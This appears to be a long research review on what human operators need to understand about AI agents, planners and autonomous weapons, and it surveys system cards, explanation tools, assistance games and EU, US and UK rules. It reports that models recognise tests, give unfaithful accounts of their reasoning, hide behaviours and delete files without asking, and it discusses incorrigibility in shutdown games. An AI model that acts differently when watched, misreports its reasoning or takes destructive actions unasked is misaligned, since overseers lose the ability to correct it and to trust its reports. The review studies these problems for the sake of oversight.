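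The warnings did not prevent the incidents, even though the people running such tests are specialists. One reason may be that a warning about a general tendency is harder to act on than one about a specific limit. A passenger who reads Waymo's statement that its cars may slow but not stop at a flooded lane on a faster road knows when to worry. But the office manager who reads that her agent "may take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" has to work out for herself that it might delete files to free up space.

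The operator also has to find the warning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading that reasoning, but the details are in section 6.6.4.10 of the system card. Even a short document may not be enough, since listeners in Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 study had a list of the information the music system used and still misjudged what it used. A developer could test a system card by giving operators a task in which one of its warnings applies and recording whether they act on it.

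Test results can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Using its new method, Anthropic found signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1 per cent of the real conversations it examined. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never mentioned being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The figures don't show that Claude behaved better, and nobody can directly check whether they match what it recognised. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer such signs when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the method works.

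Sometimes the test itself is faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 simulated tools from four tests of AI agents and found seven defects. In a medical test, a tool returned a message saying it had changed a patient's record when it had not, and the scoring software accepted that message as evidence. The score therefore showed only whether the agent had sent the right request, so a hospital could not read it as the rate of correctly updated records.

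### Is knowledge of behaviour enough?

People often rely on things they can't explain. A manager learns from experience which jobs to give a colleague, without inspecting his brain. The *AuditBench* results offer some support for treating AI systems the same way, since varied questioning revealed more than the internal tools did. Behavioural knowledge is also easier to update. When a developer releases a new model, an operator can repeat her tests in an afternoon, whereas researchers may need months to trace what has changed inside.

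Outdated knowledge of a mechanism can be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the 737, in which the cabin ventilation ran off the right engine, so they shut that engine down. In the new version, the ventilation ran off the left engine, and several instruments had correctly indicated that this was the faulty one. The damaged engine then failed and 47 people died.

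Behavioural knowledge covers only the conditions someone has tested. Even with ten guesses, the best method in *AuditBench* missed the hidden behaviour 42 per cent of the time. Ordinary chat revealed a model's special concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A user might chat with such a model for weeks and never notice that it agrees with her too readily. Lindsey expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their work without writing it down.

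Those who insist on understanding the mechanism are therefore right about aircraft and other systems where a single failure could kill many people. But that understanding has to come from the builders, and today's builders can't supply it for a language model. Teaching the operator more about neural networks would not provide it either. For work where mistakes are minor and reversible, testing on realistic cases is usually enough. Where a mistake would be serious, the operator needs protection that works even if she misunderstands the model. The office manager could try the agent on a copy of the folder, then let it work on the real one with a backup in place and no permission to delete anything or run commands.

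## Can the system explain itself or learn the goal, so that the operator needs to know less?

After a Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater, the company kept its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The change applied to every passenger without requiring any of them to learn anything. Training would have had to reach each passenger, and the next software update could have made it out of date. It seems wasteful to make operators learn something when builders can change the system so that they don't need to.

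*Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) argues that people need to understand a system only as far as that helps them reach their goals. Engineers have to know its inner workings because they change them. Someone who uses a face recognition system has to know what an identification means and under which conditions the system performs well enough, but the algorithm is almost always irrelevant to her. If a person can achieve all her goals with an opaque system, it is unclear why she should ask for a different one.

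According to this argument, users don't need to understand the algorithm, but they still need to know the system's limits. Zhou and Danks themselves call knowing a system's capabilities and functions "still a big demand". A bolder proposal is that the system should meet that demand too, by explaining its plans, describing its reasoning, working out what the operator wants or showing its decisions as it makes them.

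### Asking a planner "why not?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) examined the questions people asked about three small planning problems, and the vast majority had the form "why did you do A rather than B?" A planner can answer such a question by adding the user's alternative to the problem as a requirement, planning again and comparing the two results. For example, a passenger who asks why the car isn't taking the valley road would learn how the best route through the valley compares with the current one.

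If someone asks for more than the system can do, it is useful to tell them which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, when cooking and the match both need the evening. The software looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can meet in full, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Here the only minimal conflict is between cooking and the match. The software also looks for minimal corrections, the smallest sets of goals the parent could drop to make the rest possible. Here the parent could drop either cooking or the match.

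The software answers "Why can't I cook?" with the conflicts and "How could I find time to cook?" with the corrections. A correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also clashed with cooking, the parent could give up either cooking alone or both of the other goals. The lists grow quickly. A test problem with 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, so the software also has to choose which ones to mention.

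### Explaining the Mars rover's schedule

Crosscheck, the tool that explains why the Perseverance scheduler left out an activity, gives answers of this kind. It has been part of the mission's planning software since the first weeks after landing, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). Scientists can see from its failure notes what they might change. For example, a note may show that an activity needs the drill stowed and that no earlier activity stows it. Another may show that the heating before an activity would have to start when the heater isn't allowed to run, so the scientist has to move the activity.

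In weekly test sessions, scientists could usually tell from the notes alone what to change. But Agrawal and colleagues found that the scientists needed some background on the scheduler to understand everything on the screen, such as knowing that it places activities in order of priority. New users would need in-depth training.

Crosscheck's 2020 version could also mislead users who didn't question its output. When an activity failed for lack of energy, the tool listed everything that had used energy earlier in the plan. Suppose the rover drives in the morning, sleeps until its battery is full, and then lacks the energy for an evening experiment. The drive is on the list, but shortening it wouldn't help, because the battery was fully recharged afterward. A scientist who doesn't know that a full recharge cancels out earlier energy use may cut the drive unnecessarily.

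Crosscheck explains a schedule made by software on Earth, but the planner on the rover now determines the actual schedule, which it revises an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien. The simulation on Earth relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that what happens on Mars can differ greatly from the schedule made on Earth. So the engineers built another tool that uses data from the rover to redraw the plan with the actual times.

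The team also made the planner easier to predict. At first, they added constraints that kept activities in order and limited how far they could shift. The planning tools on Earth still leave out some of the more complex constraints that the rover's software accepts. Connell and colleagues conclude that more capabilities don't always make software better, because operators have to cope with them.

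*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that an expert on the planner also joined the operations team for about six months. Of the mission's 159 anomaly reports from October 2023 to early 2025, 25 concerned the new system, and none forced the team to return to its old method. That is a good record, but it is due as much to the training, the expert and the restrictions as to the explanations.

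### Do explanations improve decisions?

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations on about 100 people in each of three planning problems (*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*). People who could ask why a plan missed a goal found better trade-offs than people who couldn't.

Fouilhé and colleagues then compared two ways of asking the planner questions. They gave 131 people up to 15 minutes to choose goals for a family's afternoon, with a bonus for getting close to the highest possible total value. One group picked questions from a fixed list. The other group could type their own, and a language model translated between them and the planner. Average scores were almost the same, at 20.5 with the list and 20.8 with the language model out of a possible 27, but people with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

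People in an earlier pilot had often struggled to think of questions, so in the study the language model suggested some. People took 62 per cent of their questions from these suggestions. The model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. The study did not measure how accurately the model passed on the planner's answers, which matters more because users can't easily notice errors in them.

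*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) asked 128 people to judge a week's schedule for household appliances and a battery. Half could ask what would happen if, say, the dishwasher ran at another time, and learn how many pence this would add to the bill. This half were more satisfied with the schedule than the rest, but did not find it significantly easier to understand. The software always chose the cheapest schedule, so the study can't show whether explanations would have made people just as satisfied with a bad one.

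Some participants noticed that the software had no rule that the dryer should run after the washing machine. The explanations couldn't have shown them this, because the software compared two schedules that both lacked the rule.

Research on AI advice in general is less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worst on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

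Explanations can also lead people to accept bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a reason for these results. It re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had used, and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations without this feedback were associated with worse joint performance. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. The studies differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. But people who never see the outcome plausibly can't learn which explanations to distrust.

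*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on the operator's job, because someone who only accepts or rejects suggestions remains passive, however good the explanations are. Dettling and colleagues propose replacing one large AI system with many small components that people can understand. In a railway control room, one component might list the trains that a blocked section will affect between two times, while the controller decides how to reroute them. They have not yet tested this design. It would also delegate less to the system, because the controller would choose strategies and direct components as well as set goals.

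### A model's account of its own reasoning

A planner answers "why not?" by planning again, whereas a language model writes more text, which is not guaranteed to describe what led to its earlier action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that produced the behavior it explains.

A system's explanation of its answer can be plausible but not match what it did. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

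Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can read it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this reasoning was faithful. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

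Those models are old now, but written reasoning can still leave things out, such as Claude's apparent awareness that Anthropic was testing it.

A model's imperfect explanation of its decision may still help someone predict what it will do. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. An observer would then expect it to accept the same application with a higher income. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on 18 models. The explanations closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the observers' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. For an observer who was right 70 per cent of the time, closing 20 per cent of the gap would raise that to 76. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were badly misleading. The observers were language models, so people might benefit more or less.

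An office manager can ask her agent why it plans to archive a file and treat the answer as a clue. She would learn more from trial runs on a copy of the folder, which are the closest she can get to rerunning a planner.

### A machine that asks what the operator wants

Explanations help an operator check how a machine pursues her goal. Another approach is to build a machine that is uncertain about the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine share a reward that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. To do well, the machine has to learn it from her words and actions.

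Suppose an agent that is tidying the manager's folder finds 200 old drafts. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she wants them gone. Deleting them is worth 10 if she does, and −20 if she still needs them. Leaving them is worth 0, and interrupting her with a question costs 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | She wants them gone (80%) | She needs them (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
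| Delete | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 7 |

Asking is the best option, even though deleting would probably be right, because her answer prevents the agent from deleting drafts she wants to keep. If p is the estimated chance that she wants the drafts gone, deleting is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 10p − 1, so the agent deletes without asking only when p is above 0.95. If the agent were only renaming the drafts, and a mistake counted as −1 instead of −20, it would act without asking, because acting at once would be worth 7.8, more than asking.

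The same logic gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If a person tries to stop the machine, that is evidence that she doesn't want what it is doing.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only for very small problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained a Minecraft assistant that had to work out what a person was building from what they had built so far. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish with its help.

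The main objection is that the machine's model of the person can be wrong. Suppose the agent assumes that people open the files they need. Nobody has opened the drafts for two years, so it raises its estimate that nobody needs them to 99 per cent and deletes them without asking. But the law requires the company to keep them, even though nobody has had a reason to open them. Another year of watching would make the agent even more confident. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) shows that errors in how programmers set up such a machine can also remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

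The value of asking also depends on how well the manager answers. Suppose that when she needed the drafts, she objected only 13.6 per cent of the time, the rate at which testers refused a dangerous command in the Claude Code study. Asking would then be worth about 3.5, less than the value of 4 for deleting at once. The question is worth her time only if she reads it and knows enough to answer it.

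### Questions and summaries on the screen

Software can also advise people before they delegate. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how well each model does on their type of task. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Gu sorted the prompts into 30 types and calculated how often each model won on each type. The software would show the user how it classified her request and let her correct the classification. It would then choose the model with the highest win rate for that type. If comparisons on that type often end in a tie, it would take precautions, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

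A user could easily misread these figures. A 70 per cent win rate on tax questions means that people preferred the model's answers in 70 per cent of comparisons, but some of those answers may have been wrong. Frequent ties may mean that a type of task is risky, or that both models do it well. The data also come from single replies, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles long tasks. Gu has not tested the design on users, and warns that high scores could make people rely on a model too much.

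Other software helps people while the agent works. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents and found that many couldn't follow an agent's written reasoning. One who couldn't evaluate it said, "I basically trust it." The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. Another language model reads the agent's reasoning and output, and lists decisions the agent has made that the user's request left open.

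Sixteen employees of a large technology company built web applications or made short videos, with and without the panel. Six used it to discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was making, wanted something else and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared. Participants felt more involved when they had the panel, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The study relied on surveys, logs and interviews, so it doesn't show whether the finished work was better.

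The panel's usefulness depended partly on what the user knew. It showed real gaps in an algorithm to one designer with no coding background, but she considered them irrelevant and wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font. Users still have to recognise why a decision matters, even when a summary points it out.

### Who checks the explanation?

An operator who relies on explanations has to know when they fail. If she relies on a second explanation to detect those failures, she has to know when that one fails, and so on. This regress suggests that explanations change what she has to know without reducing the amount.

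In an interview with Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, the computer scientist Dan Weld gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of only brown and black dogs, which may be highly confident that a white dog is not a dog. Engineers can program a classifier to ask for help when it is uncertain, but this one would not ask because it is confident in its wrong answer. Weld wants a second AI system to look for such blind spots and discuss them with the user. However, the second system may have blind spots of its own.

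Even a faithful explanation of a system's choice can fail to reveal what information the system lacked. Suppose a vehicle with no data on slippery surfaces chooses an icy mountain road over a valley road because the mountain road scored higher. If the vehicle displays that reason, the explanation is accurate, but it doesn't tell the passenger that the scores left out the ice.

The regress ends when the operator can check something without another explanation. The manager can compare the folder with her backup, and a rover scientist can see which activities the rover completed. Explanations can also replace far more knowledge than they require. Scientists who use Crosscheck have to learn a few facts about priorities and batteries, but they no longer have to work out by hand which of dozens of activities caused a failure. But checking the outcome comes too late to help a passenger on an icy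 road, so the builders have to prevent the failure or tell her about the limit before she sets off.

Even with the four substitutes, the operator therefore still has to know a few things, none of which requires knowing how a neural network works. She has to know which important facts the system lacks, because she can't rely on its explanations or questions to reveal them. She has to know whether an explanation comes from a new calculation or is only the model's account of itself. She also has to know that the system may be wrong even when it asks no questions, and how to check its work without relying on its report. The office manager could learn all this in a minute: the agent lacks information about which records the law protects, the reasons it gives may not be the real ones, it may delete files without asking, and she can compare the folder with the backup to see what it changed.

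## Who has to understand the system, and what do laws and military rules require?

The office manager can learn in a minute that her agent may delete files without asking, but only if someone who knows tells her. Engineers at the company that built the agent may know it from their tests, or her IT department may have read it in the documentation. Most operators depend on other people's knowledge in this way. A rule that requires "understanding" therefore has to specify who must understand what, and lawmakers and defence ministries have done this differently.

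### At least one person who understands

Much of the thinking on this question began with weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The idea is that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. But the phrase didn't specify what engineers should build. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

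Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow in them. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing concerns the people. Philosophers use the word for cases such as a drunk driver who is in no state to control the car when it crashes. He is still responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to everyone who helps to design or use a machine. Their tracing condition requires at least one of those people to meet both of these requirements:

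- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The person who has to understand the system doesn't have to be its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a collision-avoidance system that steers an aircraft away from another one. Pilots can override it, but they normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, when they have no time to investigate the software. A pilot should therefore find out before the flight whether the system will let her do what she ought to do, or have somebody find out for her. She still has to trust many engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If she did her part properly and one of them didn't, responsibility for an accident may trace back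 to that person. The designers must not make her checks impossible or unduly difficult.

Writers on weapons disagree about how close the responsible person must be to the action. Some argue that a human operator has to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander keeps enough control by following proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance, which matters for anyone who sets a goal and leaves the system to pursue it. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require knowledge that a commander cannot realistically acquire.

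Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians might be present, and whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place. The general would also have to judge how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained.

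The tracing condition does not require anyone to know how a system works inside. An engineer could learn what an AI agent can do by testing it, even though nobody can explain its weights. But *AuditBench* showed that tests can miss hidden behaviour, so a developer may wrongly believe it understands an agent's possible effects.

### When each person knows half

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the necessary knowledge exists but no one person has all of it. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

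A little logic shows what has gone wrong. Let U(x) mean that person x understands the system, and R(x) that person x knows they are responsible for what it does. In this case, somebody understands and somebody is responsible:

∃x U(x) and ∃y R(y)

The tracing condition requires one person to do both:

∃x (U(x) and R(x))

The office could easily be in the same position. The agent's developers know that it sometimes deletes files without asking, but they expect customers to supervise it. The manager, who knows that her colleagues will blame her if files disappear, assumes that the agent will ask first. A one-line warning would be enough for her to meet both requirements.

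The words "in a position to understand" don't specify how easy the information must be to find. Suppose the developer puts the warning in a subsection deep in a long system card. The manager could in principle have read it. If that counts, a developer can satisfy the condition by publishing a document that hardly anyone reads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven oppose making such checks unduly difficult, but they don't say how difficult is too difficult.

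Meeting the tracing condition also doesn't mean the right person has the knowledge when it matters. Suppose an engineer in another country knows that a hospital robot treats patients as asleep only if their light is off, and accepts responsibility for this. That satisfies the condition, but the nurse on duty still can't predict which patients the robot will wake.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, address part of this problem by requiring that a person's responsibility be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. One of their scenarios is a hiring tool that scores video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, and the tool lists the candidates who reach it. Neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the tool calculates the scores. The employer has full authority over the pass mark, but without knowing what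 a score reflects, it can't tell whether a higher mark would exclude good candidates. To make the employer's responsibility proportionate, the developer could explain the scores or accept some responsibility for the results.

Responsibility gets harder to assign as the number of users grows. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that when people with different levels of expertise use the same system, responsibility can be spread so thinly that nobody feels responsible.

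It may help to work out what each person can control. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because it considers only the operator, although many other people can influence what a weapon does. The paper describes a method for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

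Calvert also lists three ways of controlling a weapon, proposed by other researchers, that require different knowledge. Someone who confines the weapon to a fixed area and set conditions has to know what it might encounter there. Someone who makes every critical decision personally needs knowledge of the situation more than knowledge of the machine. Someone who watches the weapon and intervenes when necessary must be able to recognise that it is going wrong in time to stop it. This third approach is closest to what most operators of AI agents do, and it requires the most knowledge of the system.

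### Rating a system by the operators it needs

*Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) proposes rating AI systems, whatever their internal design, on how much their operators have to know, which buyers could use to check what their staff would need to know before a purchase. The paper starts from the principle that a system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely. It defines an operator as anyone who may give the system instructions. If every passenger, including children, can tell a self-driving car what to do, then all of them are operators.

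The principle leads to four questions. How inclusive is the set of operators? How easily can they change the system's behaviour? Which tasks can the system do? And what guarantee of safety does it offer?

Srivastava observes that systems with stronger safety guarantees often have a smaller set of operators. Almost anyone can use a robot vacuum cleaner, which might pull on a cable but is unlikely to do serious damage. Industrial robots can do far more harm. Only skilled engineers change what these robots do, while day-to-day operators check that the robot behaves predictably and can shut it down from a safe area.

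Suppose a hospital's 1,000 staff send a delivery robot on 20,000 errands a year. The developer guarantees at most one serious error per 10,000 errands if the operator has taken a two-day course, and at most one per 1,000 otherwise. Only 50 of the staff have taken the course. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who may use the robot | Serious errors a year, at most | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 trained staff | 2 | 950 people have to ask someone else |
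| All 1,000 staff, in equal shares | About 19 | None in training |
| All 1,000 staff, after the course | 2 | 1,900 working days of training |

An advertised rate of "one error in 10,000 errands" would be accurate only for the trained staff, so Srivastava wants developers to state separate guarantees for different classes of operator.

The simple principle also leaves out the training that people need before they qualify as operators, so the maker of an unsafe system could always claim that the operator had too little training. To close this loophole, Srivastava changes the principle to require that people can easily learn to operate the system safely. This adds a fifth question, about the prerequisites for training, its cost, and whether people can train on the job. A robot that needed half an hour of training would score better than one that needed two days, even if both had the same guarantee.

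Srivastava thinks the system should do much of the teaching, by estimating what each operator already knows and introducing new functions gradually. He also suggests giving the system many instructions in a simulator and using its responses to build a readable model of what it can and can't do. This would let outsiders check the developer's ratings. His paper is a proposal, and it leaves open how to turn the five questions into measurements. That would be hard for an AI agent, because its range of tasks has no clear boundary and an update could make the rating wrong.

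### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to several parties. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system at work. The Act also applies to providers outside the Union that sell there, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

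The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) covers AI systems of every kind, so it applies to the office manager's employer. In its original wording, it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, taking into account the staff's existing knowledge and training and the setting in which they would use the system.

The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers and deployers to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would especially burden smaller companies. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. An employer that offers its staff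 a suitable course may therefore have done its duty, even if some of them learn little from it.

Three articles of the 2024 Act divide responsibility for understanding an AI system. The stricter rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Grimm and colleagues wanted the maker of a guard robot to disclose a similar list of known weaknesses.

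Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine. Overseers therefore mainly need to know the system's limits, and they need to know how it works inside only where this helps them interpret its output.

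Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions and monitor the system.

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applications. If the provider knows that the software is less accurate for people with career gaps, it must disclose this. It must also design the screen so that a recruiter can take the weakness into account. The company must choose a recruiter who is competent to do so and has the authority to overrule the ranking. These articles put duties on the provider and the company, but they do not require the recruiter herself to understand anything.

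None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union has postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a system already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

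The articles also leave out many of the machines that people control by goals. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military use. Cars and aircraft come under their own laws, and the Union plans to add similar requirements to those laws. The 2026 regulation moves machinery, which includes many robots, into the same group. The Commission now has to add requirements based on Articles 8 to 15 of the Act to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. That range includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, which is also not among the other articles the regulation carries over. A factory robot may therefore have to come with instructions and a design that an overseer can understand, without the factory having to choose a competent overseer.

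### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Military rules focus more on the operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current wording dates from January 2023. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines, so an AI agent that attacked computer networks would fall outside it.

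Judgment over the use of force depends on knowing what the weapon will do. The 2023 text requires the armed services to train operators and commanders in how a weapon's autonomy works and what it can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and to review this training periodically. The weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The U.S. Department of Defense also expects everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care.

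The directive describes the checks on the weapon in more detail than the checks on the people. It requires engineers to verify the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, but it sets no standard for how well an operator must be able to predict what the weapon will do. The phrase "trained operators" also allows Srivastava's loophole, since a contractor could defend a confusing screen by arguing that the operators needed more training.

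The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported as a deadline in early September. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In late July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A commander who misreads such a label may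 expect more control than the weapon allows.

Congress may turn part of the directive into law, which would be harder for a president to change. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

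### Britain's principle of understanding

Britain's Ministry of Defence goes further than the other authorities by making understanding a separate principle. Under its 2022 policy, AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means to achieve this. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a card from a training tool for defence project teams, reproduces the policy. People may need to know a system's purposes, the right environment for using it, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it might fail. How much they need to understand depends on their role and the system.

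A companion card, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, suggests a depth for each role. It is a guide for discussion and not binding policy.

| Role | What the person should understand |
|---|---|
| Operator | How to deploy, monitor and manage the system; how it behaves, how it fails and where its limits are |
| Supervisor | The system's performance and risks, more broadly than the operator |
| Decision-maker above the operators | Capabilities, strategic risks, ethical implications and rules of governance |
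| Developer | The design in depth, including the model's architecture, the origin of its data and its vulnerabilities |

In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the operator needs a functional model and the developer a structural one. This division makes sense when developers know how a machine fails and can tell the operator. It works less well for a neural network, because even a complete description of the architecture doesn't reveal everything the trained model will do.

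The policy acknowledges that people can't fully explain some "black box" systems. The ministry can still use them, but people must be able to audit the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable. An accountable officer who knows little about AI may be satisfied too easily.

The ministry also wants suppliers, allies and civilians to understand the system, as well as its own staff. It does not promise complete transparency, partly for national security reasons.

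### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Meaningful human control was a central theme by 2014, but Liu and Xu point out that in 2025 the concept still had no universally accepted definition and was not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

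Governments have found it easier to agree on more modest wording. In 2023, the treaty's group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. It recommends that states, when necessary, limit what a weapon can target and where and for how long it can operate, and give human operators appropriate training and instructions. The report leaves the content of that training to each country. The group has since worked on a fuller text.

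### What the rules ask for and how anyone would check

| Rule | Who must understand | What | How deeply | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 (2026 wording) | Staff who use or run AI systems | AI, in the setting where they use it | No guaranteed level | No set test |
| EU, Article 13 (not yet in application) | The deployer | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and output | Enough to use the output appropriately | The provider documents and assesses the system before sale |
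| EU, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet in application) | The people who oversee the system | Capacities, limitations and the risk of relying on it too much | "Properly", with the "necessary" competence | The provider assesses the design; the deployer chooses the people |
| US directive (2023) | Operators and commanders | How the weapon's autonomy functions, its capabilities and its limits | Enough for "appropriate" judgment | Tests of the weapon; periodic reviews of training |
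| UK principle (2022) | "Relevant individuals" in every role | Depends on the role | "Appropriately" | Audits that satisfy whoever is accountable |
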